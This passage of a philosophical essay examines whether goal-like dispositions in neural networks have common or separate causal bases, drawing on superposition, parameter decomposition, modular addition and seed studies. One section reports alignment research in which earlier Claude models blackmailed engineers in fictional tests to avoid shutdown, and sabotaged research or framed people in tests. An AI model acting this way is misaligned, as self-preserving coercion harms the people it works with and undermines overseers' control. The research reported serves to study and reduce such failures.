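The argument of Ramsey and colleagues therefore applies to some claims about goals, such as the claim that an agent ran to the right because it wanted the coin and not because it wanted the key. It does not apply to the claim that the agent's pursuit of coins has a causal basis, because a basis need not be discrete, although it must be sufficient and operative, as the 1982 definition requires.

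### Three features in two units

The superposition hypothesis gives a more exact account of how a network can store several things in the same units. Williams and colleagues, who trace the hypothesis to Elhage and colleagues (2022), explain that researchers proposed it after finding neurons that respond to unrelated properties of the input. According to the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and these directions are almost at right angles, so a layer can represent more features than it has neurons.

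A network with three inputs, two hidden units and three outputs can serve as an example. Each input signals a different feature, and each output should respond only to the matching feature. Two hidden units have room for only two directions at right angles, so the network places its three directions 120 degrees apart:

*d*₁ = (1, 0)

*d*₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

*d*₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If feature 2 is present, for instance, the hidden units take the values −1/2 and √3/2. The network reads the features out with the same numbers it used to write them in. Each output multiplies the hidden values by the two numbers in its own direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called a ReLU. The response of output *i* to feature *j* is therefore

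max(0, *d*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ)

The product is 1 when the two directions are the same and −1/2 when they are different. The ReLU turns −1/2 into 0, so each output responds fully to its own feature and not at all to the others.

The first hidden unit is aligned with feature 1. Deleting it removes the response to feature 1 and weakens the responses to the other two features. Each row of the table shows how strongly each of the three outputs responds to its own feature after a change.

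| Change to the network | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the first hidden unit | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Delete the second hidden unit | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Delete feature 1's read-out weights | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the second hidden unit, the network also confuses features 2 and 3, because both outputs respond with 1/4 to either feature. Deleting the read-out weights for feature 1 removes only the response to that feature.

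In this network the features share units but not weights, because every weight leads either from one feature's input or to one feature's output. In a deeper network, they share weights too. Suppose we add a second pair of hidden units and connect each original unit to its counterpart with a weight of 1. Setting the first of these middle weights to zero has the same effects as deleting the first hidden unit. That weight supplies the whole response to feature 1 and a quarter of the response to each of the others. The basis of the response to feature 1 therefore includes the middle weight, which other dispositions share, and parts that belong to it alone, such as the read-out weights.

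Sharing weights also lets the stimulus for one disposition interfere with the manifestation of another. If features 1 and 2 are both present, each of their outputs is 1/2 instead of 1. If all three features are present, their directions cancel and every output is 0. The weights have not changed, so the network keeps all three dispositions, but the stimulus for each masks the manifestations of the others. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together.

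### One basis for several dispositions

This example doesn't rule out a shared weight being part of a causal basis. The free electrons in a metal are part of the causal basis of its electrical conductivity, even though they also carry heat.

The stimulus and the manifestation connect the electrons to one disposition rather than the other on a given occasion. The electrons are an operative part of what suffices for a current when there is a voltage, and of what suffices for a flow of heat when there is a difference in temperature. Calling a state a basis is therefore incomplete unless we also specify the disposition's stimulus and manifestation, and the same state can be related to many such pairs.

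The same reasoning applies to the network. Both middle weights are always present, but only the first belongs to the basis of all three responses. The second belongs to the basis of the responses to features 2 and 3 only, because feature 1 leaves the second hidden unit at 0.

Two dispositions can share much of their basis without sharing all of it. Some of the heat in a metal travels through vibrations of its atoms, so the complete basis of its thermal conductivity includes these vibrations as well as free electrons. In the network, the read-out weights distinguish the complete basis of one response from that of another. If two dispositions had exactly the same complete basis, this would count against Armstrong's view that a disposition is identical to its basis, because both would be identical to the same thing and therefore to each other. The view of Prior and colleagues allows distinct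 dispositions to have the same complete basis.

An engineer who wants to remove one disposition is usually better off targeting the parts that only that disposition uses. Deleting either the middle weight or feature 1's read-out weights removes the response to feature 1, but only deleting the read-out weights leaves the responses to other features intact. This difference does not make the read-out weights more a part of the causal basis than the middle weight.

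### Splitting a weight matrix into components

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which directions stand for which features, so researchers cannot simply look up the shared and unshared parts. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that try to find them by splitting up the weights themselves. The methods write a weight matrix *W* as a sum of very simple matrices:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙᵀ

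When the matrix receives activations *x*, each component multiplies its vector *u* by the number *v* · *x*. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes *v* as the direction a component reads and *u* as the direction it writes. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows the methods to separate features in superposition.

A matrix has endless decompositions of this kind, so the methods search for one with particular properties. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, list four:

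- The components add up to the network's actual weights.
- As few components as possible matter for any one input.
- Any set that includes the components that matter for an input is sufficient to compute the output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The ideal decomposition of the weights into the hidden units of the three-feature network has three components, each of which maps one input to that feature's direction. When only feature 1 is present, its component is needed, but removing all or part of the other two changes nothing.

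The methods differ mainly in how they determine which components matter. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes three. Attribution-based parameter decomposition estimates how much each component contributes to the output. Stochastic parameter decomposition learns which components it can weaken at random without harm, so it needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial method, VPD, looks for the combination of ablations that does the most damage.

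The middle layer of the three-feature network has a matrix that passes on its input unchanged. We can write this matrix as a sum of three components, each of which reads one feature's direction and writes two thirds of what it reads back along the same direction. With all three components, the response to feature 1 is 1. To test whether only the component for feature 1 matters when that feature is present, we can weaken the other two by random amounts, from nothing to complete removal. The response then averages 5/6. An adversary would remove both completely, which lowers the response to 2/3. The other two components therefore matter more than the random test suggests, and it would be more accurate to treat the layer as shared by all three features.

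Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reports that 28 million of these are outside the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors and back. Earlier work with the stochastic method had decomposed only one layer of GPT-2 small. VPD's attention components typically spanned several heads. One responds to some linking verbs, such as "is", and works with another to detect "it" followed by such a verb.

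VPD achieved a better balance between using few parts and reproducing the model's output than transcoders trained with standard objectives did, and its components were about as easy to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues also used what they had learned about the components to edit the weights by hand, which predictably changed how the model predicts emotions. This was only a proof of concept, but knowledge of a causal basis should make such interventions possible.

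These models are still tiny compared with the ones people use every day. *Targeted Recovery* reduces the computation needed by looking only for the components that process a chosen set of data, which might suit a search for the basis of a single disposition. The survey reports that in 2025 Olah and colleagues raised the more basic question of whether a network's mechanisms add up in its weights, as the methods assume. It concludes that researchers are still evaluating how far parameter decomposition can scale and what its components mean.

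### Whether components are better candidates than neurons or heads

The components have one clear advantage over features found in activations: they are made of weights, so they exist before any prompt, as a causal basis must. Activation features can also vary with the random seed used to find them. However, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found that about 70% of the features in a small dictionary recurred in all the larger ones they tested.

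Neurons and heads also have lasting weights, but they can be poor units for separating dispositions. Deleting one hidden unit in the three-feature network affects all three responses, and a head in a language model can contain parts of several mechanisms that are also spread across other heads. A single component can cover a mechanism that spans several neurons or heads.

The requirement that any larger set also be sufficient is close to the philosophical condition that a basis work in every permitted state of the rest of the network. VPD tests a much wider range of cases than ordinary ablation, but only cases in which other components are weaker than usual. A set that passes could still fail if another component became stronger or reversed its effect.

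Searching for as few components as possible can also leave out part of a complete basis. In the earlier network of three units, any two are enough to make the network act, so the method could treat the third as removable, although the complete basis includes all three. The method would have to keep all three only if it had to reproduce the exact sum of their outputs. The result therefore depends on how precisely researchers specify the manifestation, as it does in searches for circuits.

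Another difference is that these methods determine which components matter for one input at a time, while a disposition covers many inputs. To find the basis of an agent's pursuit of coins, researchers would have to combine the components that matter in different levels of the game and exclude those that matter only for something else, such as displaying the score. Bushnaq and colleagues designed VPD partly for this kind of combination, since a component that survives adversarial tests on each input should be safer to include in a general account.

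Bushnaq and colleagues call components with the right properties strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They also assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. The causal thesis requires neither assumption. If a network had no such mechanisms, its dispositions would still have bases, but the bases would overlap so heavily that listing their components would do little to explain why the network has one disposition rather than another.

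## One goal in many situations: a common basis or several

Suppose researchers find the weights that make an agent pursue a coin on a ledge. Those weights might also explain why it pursues coins everywhere else, or the agent might rely on different weights in each kind of level.

### Dispositions with many tracks

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle pointed out that many dispositions involve more than one kind of stimulus and response. A hard object resists deformation, makes a sharp sound when struck, and hurts people who bump into it. To show her heroine's particular kind of pride, Jane Austen had to describe what the heroine did, said and felt in many situations. Philosophers call such dispositions multi-track. Goal-dispositions are multi-track too, since an agent has one only if it acts suitably across a range of situations.

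Even fragility seems to have several tracks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether splintering or the collapse of a house of cards also manifests fragility, and whether twisting or shaking counts as a stimulus. It distinguishes conventional dispositions, which have simple names like "fragile", from canonical ones, whose names state the stimulus and the manifestation, such as the disposition to break in response to being struck. "Pursues coins" works like a conventional name for a list of canonical dispositions, such as reaching the coin when it is on a ledge and reaching it when it is behind the starting point.

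E. J. Lowe denied that multi-track dispositions exist. He held that each disposition has just one type of manifestation, so an object that seems to have a multi-track disposition really has several dispositions. Barbara Vetter argues that multi-track dispositions are the rule, because many stimuli vary in degree and each degree can correspond to a different response. For example, an electron repels another electron with a different force at every distance, which gives its disposition infinitely many tracks.

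If Vetter is right, we cannot determine how many bases there are by counting tracks. For example, nobody would posit a separate basis for each distance between two electrons. We need a way to test whether different tracks have the same cause.

### A hundred sentences

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences such as "John is bald", "John is happy" and "Harry is bald". One theory has 100 rules, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has a rule for each name, a rule for each predicate and a rule for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a speaker's understanding of the sentences fits both equally well.

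*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) traces this problem to W. V. Quine's objection to Noam Chomsky. Chomsky held that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules that they cannot state. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules guide a speaker if several sets fit everything the speaker says.

Evans answered by looking at the causes of the speaker's understanding. One possible speaker has 100 separate dispositions, each with its own basis. Another has 20 states, one for each word, and each state helps produce the understanding of ten sentences. When the second speaker hears "John is bald", the state for "John" and the state for "bald" together produce the understanding. Evans insisted that the states must really be causes. Otherwise we could redescribe anyone who understood the 100 sentences as having 20 states, and the two speakers would not differ.

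The speakers should learn differently. Suppose both understand every sentence about John and then learn what "Harry is bald" means. The speaker with 20 states now has a state for "Harry" and should understand the other nine sentences about Harry without further teaching. The speaker with 100 dispositions would have to learn each of those separately.

The two speakers should also lose understanding in different ways. If an injury destroys the state for "John", the speaker with 20 states can no longer understand any of the ten sentences about John but still understands the other 90. An injury could leave the other speaker unable to understand only "John is bald". That would be hard to explain in the speaker with 20 states, because each of the two states used to understand this sentence is also used for nine others.

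Martin Davies developed these tests into a general requirement that the causal structure inside a speaker mirror the structure of the theory. He also counted how a speaker revises interpretations as evidence. If the speaker with 20 states comes to believe that "John" names someone else, that speaker should reinterpret all ten sentences containing "John" together.

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Davies extended the idea to neural networks. He asked whether one mechanism acts as a "causal common factor" in all the steps from input to output that follow a common pattern. If it does, the process is causally systematic with respect to that pattern. To have tacit knowledge of a rule, a network must also have meaningful inputs and outputs, and the inputs the rule covers must share some property that engages the mechanism.

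### Whether language models pass

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations would fail the last requirement. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns may share no property that could engage a common mechanism.

Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical, as long as inputs with similar meanings have vectors close enough together for the same mechanism to process them. For single words, a transformer may meet Davies's stricter requirement, since every occurrence of the token "coffee" starts from the same vector, apart from any information about its position. But paraphrases that use different words need Budding's weaker version.

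Her main evidence for a common mechanism is a 2022 study of GPT-J, an early language model, by Kevin Meng and colleagues. It introduced the method behind the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. To decide which weights to edit, the researchers corrupted the model's activations until it no longer answered a factual prompt correctly, then restored activations until the correct answer returned. This pointed to MLPs in the middle layers.

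In most cases the edits changed the answers to paraphrases of the prompt and left unrelated facts alone. If the model had memorized each sentence about the tower separately, an edit designed for one prompt should have changed only the answer to that prompt. A common factor for all facts about location would have made the edit change answers about other landmarks too. Budding concludes that the MLP acts as a kind of causal common factor, though she calls the evidence preliminary.

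Both success rates were below 100%. Budding also cites Peter Hase and colleagues, who found in 2023 that edits at other locations worked about as well as edits where the tracing method had located the fact. An edit can therefore succeed without changing the original basis. Many paraphrases also contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so an edit could link that name to "Rome" no matter where the model had stored the original fact. The results are good evidence that the paraphrases pass through a shared stage, but weaker evidence that this stage held the fact before the edit.

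### Testing a goal

Evans's example has a close counterpart for goals. An agent that pursues ten kinds of object across ten kinds of terrain might have 100 separate rules, such as one for keys on ledges and another for keys in pits. Or it might have ten states that make it seek the different objects and ten skills for crossing the different terrains. If we train an agent of each kind to seek coins everywhere but keys only on open ground, the one with 20 components should seek a key on a ledge the first time it sees one.

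Testing what the agent loses requires changing its weights. In the simple agent described earlier, a weight *g* multiplied each move's progress towards the coin. An agent with a common basis has one *g* for all levels, while an agent with separate bases has a separate *g* for each kind of level, active only in levels of that kind. If all these weights are positive and equal, the two agents make exactly the same moves.

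Suppose researchers study only levels with the coin on a ledge, find the weight that makes the agent seek it there, and set that weight to zero. The table shows whether each agent still reaches coins after this deletion and after two others.

| Weights deleted | Agent | Coin ahead | Coin on a ledge | Coin behind the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g*, as found in ledge levels | Common basis | No | No | No |
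| *g*, as found in ledge levels | Separate bases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weights that detect coins | Either | No | No | No |
| Weights that control climbing | Either | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the first deletion distinguishes the agents, because the other two produce the same patterns of loss for different reasons. If an agent with three separate bases loses its coin detector, it stops pursuing coins in every situation and appears to have a common basis. If an agent with a common basis loses its ability to climb, it fails only on ledges and appears to have separate bases. Researchers therefore need to check that the edited agent can still detect coins and climb.

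Reversing the weight's sign is a sharper test than deleting it, because many kinds of damage make an agent miss a coin but few would make it skillfully flee from one. After the reversal, an agent with a common basis should flee from coins everywhere, while an agent with separate bases should flee only from coins on ledges.

A real agent could fall between the two. Suppose its attraction to a coin is the sum of a general weight and a weight for the terrain, each 0.6, and it makes a detour only if the sum is at least 1. Deleting the general weight lowers the attraction to 0.6 everywhere, so the agent never makes a detour. Deleting the ledge weight prevents detours only on ledges. The complete basis of the agent's pursuit in any terrain therefore has a general part and a local part.

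The experiments on mazes and Sokoban mostly changed the target location or route that an agent represented, so they did not include this test. In Yavuz's study of language models, neurons that could flip the answer to one question had only weak effects on the answers to others. Separate bases would produce that pattern, but the questions were about different facts, not one goal in different situations.

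### Many influences or one general goal

Shard theory (Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, 2022) predicts that training will produce many influences on an agent's decisions, each active in particular contexts. It also applies to trained networks. In the paper's main example, a baby tastes juice and finds it rewarding. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the drinking, such as those that make the baby reach for a juice pouch in view. Later rewards add ways of getting juice in other situations. Together, these computations form a "shard", a set of computations that were reinforced together and that influence decisions when the context activates them. People and agents have many shards, and their behavior depends on which are active and how strongly.

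On this view, training does not directly tend to produce a goal that covers every situation. When an agent finds coins on open ground, reward strengthens the computations that were active there. If different computations lead it to coins on ledges, reward strengthens those separately.

The opposing view is that training favors one general goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons to expect this in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which considers when training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Such a network can work out what to do in situations that no stored rule covers, so varied training should favor it. It can also be simpler than a long list of rules, and the saving grows with the number of cases. In Evans's language, ten objects and ten terrains need 100 separate rules or 20 shared components, while 100 of each need 10,000 rules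 or 200 components.

This argument depends on how varied the training is and how strongly the training process favors simplicity. If the agent meets only three kinds of level, three rules may be easier to learn than a general search. Narrow fine-tuning on bad advice tends to produce general misalignment because the general solution is more stable and efficient. This finding supports the second view in one setting, but it does not show that every general disposition has a single basis.

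The two views also overlap. A shard can grow to cover more contexts as training continues, and an agent could have one shard for coins that is active wherever it detects a coin. In the table, that agent would belong with those that have a common basis. An agent with a general goal may also have habits that let it act without searching in familiar situations. The views differ most on an agent's behavior in unfamiliar contexts, where a shard may be inactive under shard theory but a general goal should still guide the agent.

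### Training that carries over and training that does not

Research on AI models' ethical behavior provides some evidence about carry-over between contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models, earlier versions of which had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Avoiding such behavior is more a broad disposition than a goal with one outcome, but it raises the same question of whether the behavior has a common basis across situations.

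The researchers gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
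| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data contained only conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model helped them think it through. In the tests, the model faced the dilemma itself and could take actions. Training on advice still worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the tests, and it produced the best overall result on a separate, broader assessment. Misbehavior was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as well as their subject.

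Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well reduced one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like cases lowered misbehavior on the tests but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never committed blackmail in the test but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Two kinds of training can therefore produce nearly the same behavior in one context and different behavior elsewhere.

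Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging overall. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes of Kutasov and colleagues, because they tried many datasets and singled out the ones that generalized best.

Selection also affects the results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), where AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also helped on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in long conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and in larger models. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-20B to reproduce an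 OpenAI result in which training on traits such as truthfulness improved behavior in new domains. The effects were much weaker in other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

### Carry-over without a common basis

If training changes a basis that many contexts share, we should expect the effects of training in one context to carry over to the others. We have less reason to expect this if each context has its own basis. Suppose we initially think the two possibilities equally likely, and expect carry-over in 80% of cases with a common basis and 30% of cases with separate bases. Observing carry-over should then raise our confidence in a common basis from 50% to about 73%, while observing none should lower it to about 22%. These figures are invented to show how a result can be evidence without being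 proof.

Carry-over can occur with separate bases because training may change an earlier process that affects all of them. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude sometimes treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training might therefore have made the model quicker to treat new scenarios as ones in which it should act as Claude. That change could activate several existing dispositions at once, much as a better coin detector would improve an agent's performance in every kind of level.

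The training could also have changed several bases directly. Documents about a constitution discuss many situations, and gradual adjustments to shared weights can affect otherwise separate computations.

A failure to carry over is not decisive either. Training on ledges might leave an agent's general pursuit of coins intact and add a local rule that blocks it on ledges. The agent would then stop seeking coins there but continue elsewhere, as if its pursuit on ledges had a separate basis. Similarly, training on test-like cases may teach a model to recognize such cases and suppress a response in them, while the basis of that response remains. To tell a local block from a separate basis, researchers would have to find what the training changed, undo part of it and test the model in several contexts.

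### One disposition or several

If an agent has separate bases for different situations, we might say that it has either several dispositions or one disposition with a disjunctive basis. Consider a building with a fire detector in every room, each connected to its own alarm. We would naturally say that the building has one disposition, to sound an alarm if there is a fire. But a fire in the kitchen triggers only the kitchen detector, and removing that detector would not affect the response to a fire in the attic.

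Under Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's distinctness thesis, we can count one disposition here, because having a disposition is having some basis or other for the response. Armstrong identifies dispositions with their bases, so it is more natural for him to count one for each detector, though he could also identify the general disposition with the whole arrangement. For Lowe, the count depends on how we describe the manifestation. The building may have one disposition if sounding an alarm is one type of response, but it has at least two if sounding the kitchen alarm and sounding the attic alarm are different types.

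Several dispositions can also share a basis, as when Evans's 20 states underlie the understanding of 100 sentences. *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* connects a revised version of Davies's criterion to cases in which several dispositions have the same categorical base. It also distinguishes whether an implicit rule is psychologically real from whether the rule itself has effects. Similarly, a goal could be a real disposition of an agent even if only the bases of that disposition cause the agent's moves.

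To sound an alarm wherever a fire starts, the building needs a detector in every room. The basis of this general disposition is therefore a conjunction, and calling it a "disjunctive basis" is misleading. Only the list of detectors that might operate on a given occasion is disjunctive. The 1982 definition requires a basis to be causally operative, but no single fire makes all the detectors operate. For a multi-track disposition, it therefore seems best to require that each part of the basis operate on at least one track, but not necessarily on every track.

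The same account fits an agent with a separate *g* for each kind of level. It can have one disposition to pursue coins, whose complete basis is all the weights together. But calling this one disposition doesn't justify generalizing from the levels that researchers have tested, because a working *g* for one kind of level is no evidence that the agent has one for another kind.

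## The same behavior from different mechanisms across training runs

Separate training runs can also produce agents that pursue the same goal with different weights. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Engineers who train a network twice with different seeds get two different sets of weights, which often produce much the same behavior. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson used this kind of variation among glasses and eggshells to argue that a disposition is not identical to its causal basis.

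### Three arguments for the distinctness thesis

Their first argument is that different fragile things have different bases. If fragility were identical to the bonding of a wine glass, it should also be identical to the structure of an eggshell. The bonding and the structure would then be identical to each other, which they are not. Philosophers call a property multiply realizable when it can have different bases in different objects.

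The second argument would apply even if every fragile thing had the same bonding. A material could have been fragile without that bonding, so in some possible world fragility and the bonding are different properties. But true identities hold in every possible world. If water is H₂O, for example, it could not have been anything else. So fragility and the bonding are different properties in the actual world too.

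According to the third argument, an object can have the bonding without being fragile, because it might also have an internal structure that overrides the effect of the bonding and keeps the object from breaking when struck.

Armstrong replied that the identity is contingent, meaning that it could have been false. On his view, "fragility" works like "the tallest building in the city", which refers to one building but could have referred to another. "Fragility" refers to whichever property makes a thing break when struck. This answers the second argument, but it also implies that if different properties make glasses and eggshells break, glasses and eggshells do not share a single property of fragility.

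Stephen Mumford identified each instance of a disposition with an instance of its basis, without identifying the types. On his view, this glass's fragility is its bonding and this shell's fragility is its structure, which doesn't imply that bonding and structure are the same type of property. The first argument therefore fails against his view. It would apply again if one object had two bases for the same disposition at once. A network might have them if several of its circuits were each sufficient for the disposition, unless those circuits were parts of a single basis.

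McKitrick criticizes a similar proposal about instances with her example of a 21-pound package on a crude scale. If the package's weighing over 20 pounds is the same instance as its weighing 21 pounds, then so is its weighing less than 30 pounds. We would then have to say that its weighing less than 30 pounds tipped the scale, which seems wrong.

McKitrick also objects to the arguments themselves. Against the second, she points out that if the bonding might not have been the basis of fragility, it follows only that some possible object is fragile and breaks because of something else, and that object could still have the bonding. Against the third, she argues that an object whose bonding is swamped may still be fragile, with its fragility masked. If it is not fragile, the bonding was not sufficient for breaking and so was never the complete basis.

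The same is true of the earlier network that acts when the outputs of its three units add up to at least 2. A fourth unit that outputs −2 would stop the network from acting, but the basis would then be incomplete, because the complete basis includes the absence of anything that subtracts too much.

The distinctness thesis also helps to support the impotence thesis, which holds that dispositions cause nothing because their bases fully cause the behavior. The argument needs the causal thesis to ensure that every disposition has a basis, and the distinctness thesis to rule out that the disposition is that basis and therefore a cause.

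The first argument is the most useful for thinking about neural networks, because researchers can look for actual examples of two networks with the same disposition but different bases.

### Differences that are only a matter of labels

Two networks can have different weights and the same behavior without having different mechanisms. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with all their connections, changes many entries in the weight matrices, but the network still computes exactly the same function. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent ways.

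If the causal basis is the exact list of weights, each of these networks has a different basis. But someone who identifies dispositions with their bases could reply that the basis is the pattern of connections, which all the networks share. A more convincing example requires networks that reach the same answers in different ways, however we label their parts.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way with the 59 numbers from 0 to 58. They studied two algorithms that both arrange the numbers around a circle.

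A 12-hour clock shows how the algorithms work. Each hour is 30 degrees from the next, so 3 is at 90 degrees and 10 is at 300 degrees.

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already discovered in a trained network, adds the angles. The total of 390 degrees is a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. The network stores each number as a pair of coordinates, a cosine and a sine, so it uses identities such as

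cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

This requires multiplying a value from one input by a value from the other, which a transformer can do with its attention heads.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Measured around the center of the clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, as is the midpoint between 12 and 1. The midpoint between 6 and 7 is on the opposite side, at 195 degrees. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the center. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network finds the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on.

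For this method, it doesn't matter which side of the center the midpoint is on. The network can therefore use absolute values instead of multiplying its inputs. An MLP with ReLUs can easily compute an absolute value, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that the Clock algorithm lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the clock. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the center, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close to it and give only a weak signal. The formulas for the logit of a possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* show the difference:

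Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the second formula approaches zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite points.

The networks make up for such errors by using several circles that order the numbers differently, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their main Pizza network to one circle, it answered 32.8% of problems correctly. With three circles it answered 91.4%, compared with 100% for their main Clock network. When the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

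These two networks also differed in architecture. In the Pizza network, the researchers had fixed the attention to be the same for every input. They then trained many networks with settings between the two. Networks with stronger attention tended to use the Clock algorithm and those with weaker attention the Pizza algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention before the Clock algorithm became more common. The two algorithms therefore differ more like the bases of fragility in a glass and an eggshell than like those in two glasses from the same factory. However, Zhong and colleagues report that the initial weights can also affect which algorithm a network learns.

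Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Among networks with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% passed. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) challenges the claim that the Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms. It reports that networks of both kinds carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that certain sets of remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

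In one Pizza network, a group of neurons supports answers about four apart. Other groups support answers with different spacings, and the correct answer is the one all the groups support. The same description fits a Clock network.

Someone who identifies dispositions with their bases could say that this shared organization is the basis in both networks, so the example does not show that one disposition has two bases. But the more detailed descriptions predict differences that the abstract one does not. When Zhong and colleagues restricted each network to one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two inputs, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The operative properties of the weights therefore differ, even if the two networks also share one.

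Modular addition is also unusual because researchers can test every possible input, since there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 ordered pairs of numbers. If both networks answer all of them correctly, they fully share the disposition to give the right answer. Their logits differ, however, so they don't share the disposition to give each answer a particular probability. Networks that learn modular addition are therefore a real case of multiple realizability, provided that the manifestation is just the answer.

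### Language models that differ only in their seeds

Comparing networks with the same architecture and training data is a stricter test. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares 50 language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Within each size, the models differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

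Average accuracy was generally similar across seeds, except for two of the largest models, whose training had been unstable. Probes for features such as parts of speech also found similar information in models with different seeds.

The models agreed much less about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options that the models chose equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

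These models therefore had similar scores but different dispositions to answer particular questions. Some of the disagreement may come from questions on which such small models were close to guessing. The study compared answers and decoded information, not circuits, so it doesn't show whether models that gave the same answer reached it in the same way.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the components of four small models that differed only in their seeds in *Embryology of a Language Model*. Each model had 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. For each of many tokens in context, they estimated whether each head promoted or suppressed that token by measuring how small changes to the head's weights related to changes in the model's predictions. This gave 16 numbers per token, which they reduced to a map that placed tokens with similar numbers close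 together.

The maps of all four models had the same overall shape. Tokens that began words, ended words or continued a repeated pattern fell in similar regions, and spaces and line breaks formed a projection that the researchers called a "spacing fin". The fin developed differently during training in two of the models, but all four ended up with one.

However, the heads with particular functions were in different places. The table identifies each head by its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from 0. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before a position, current-token heads attend to the token at that position, and induction heads continue repeated patterns.

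| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1 and 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6 and 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0 and 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1 and 1:3 |

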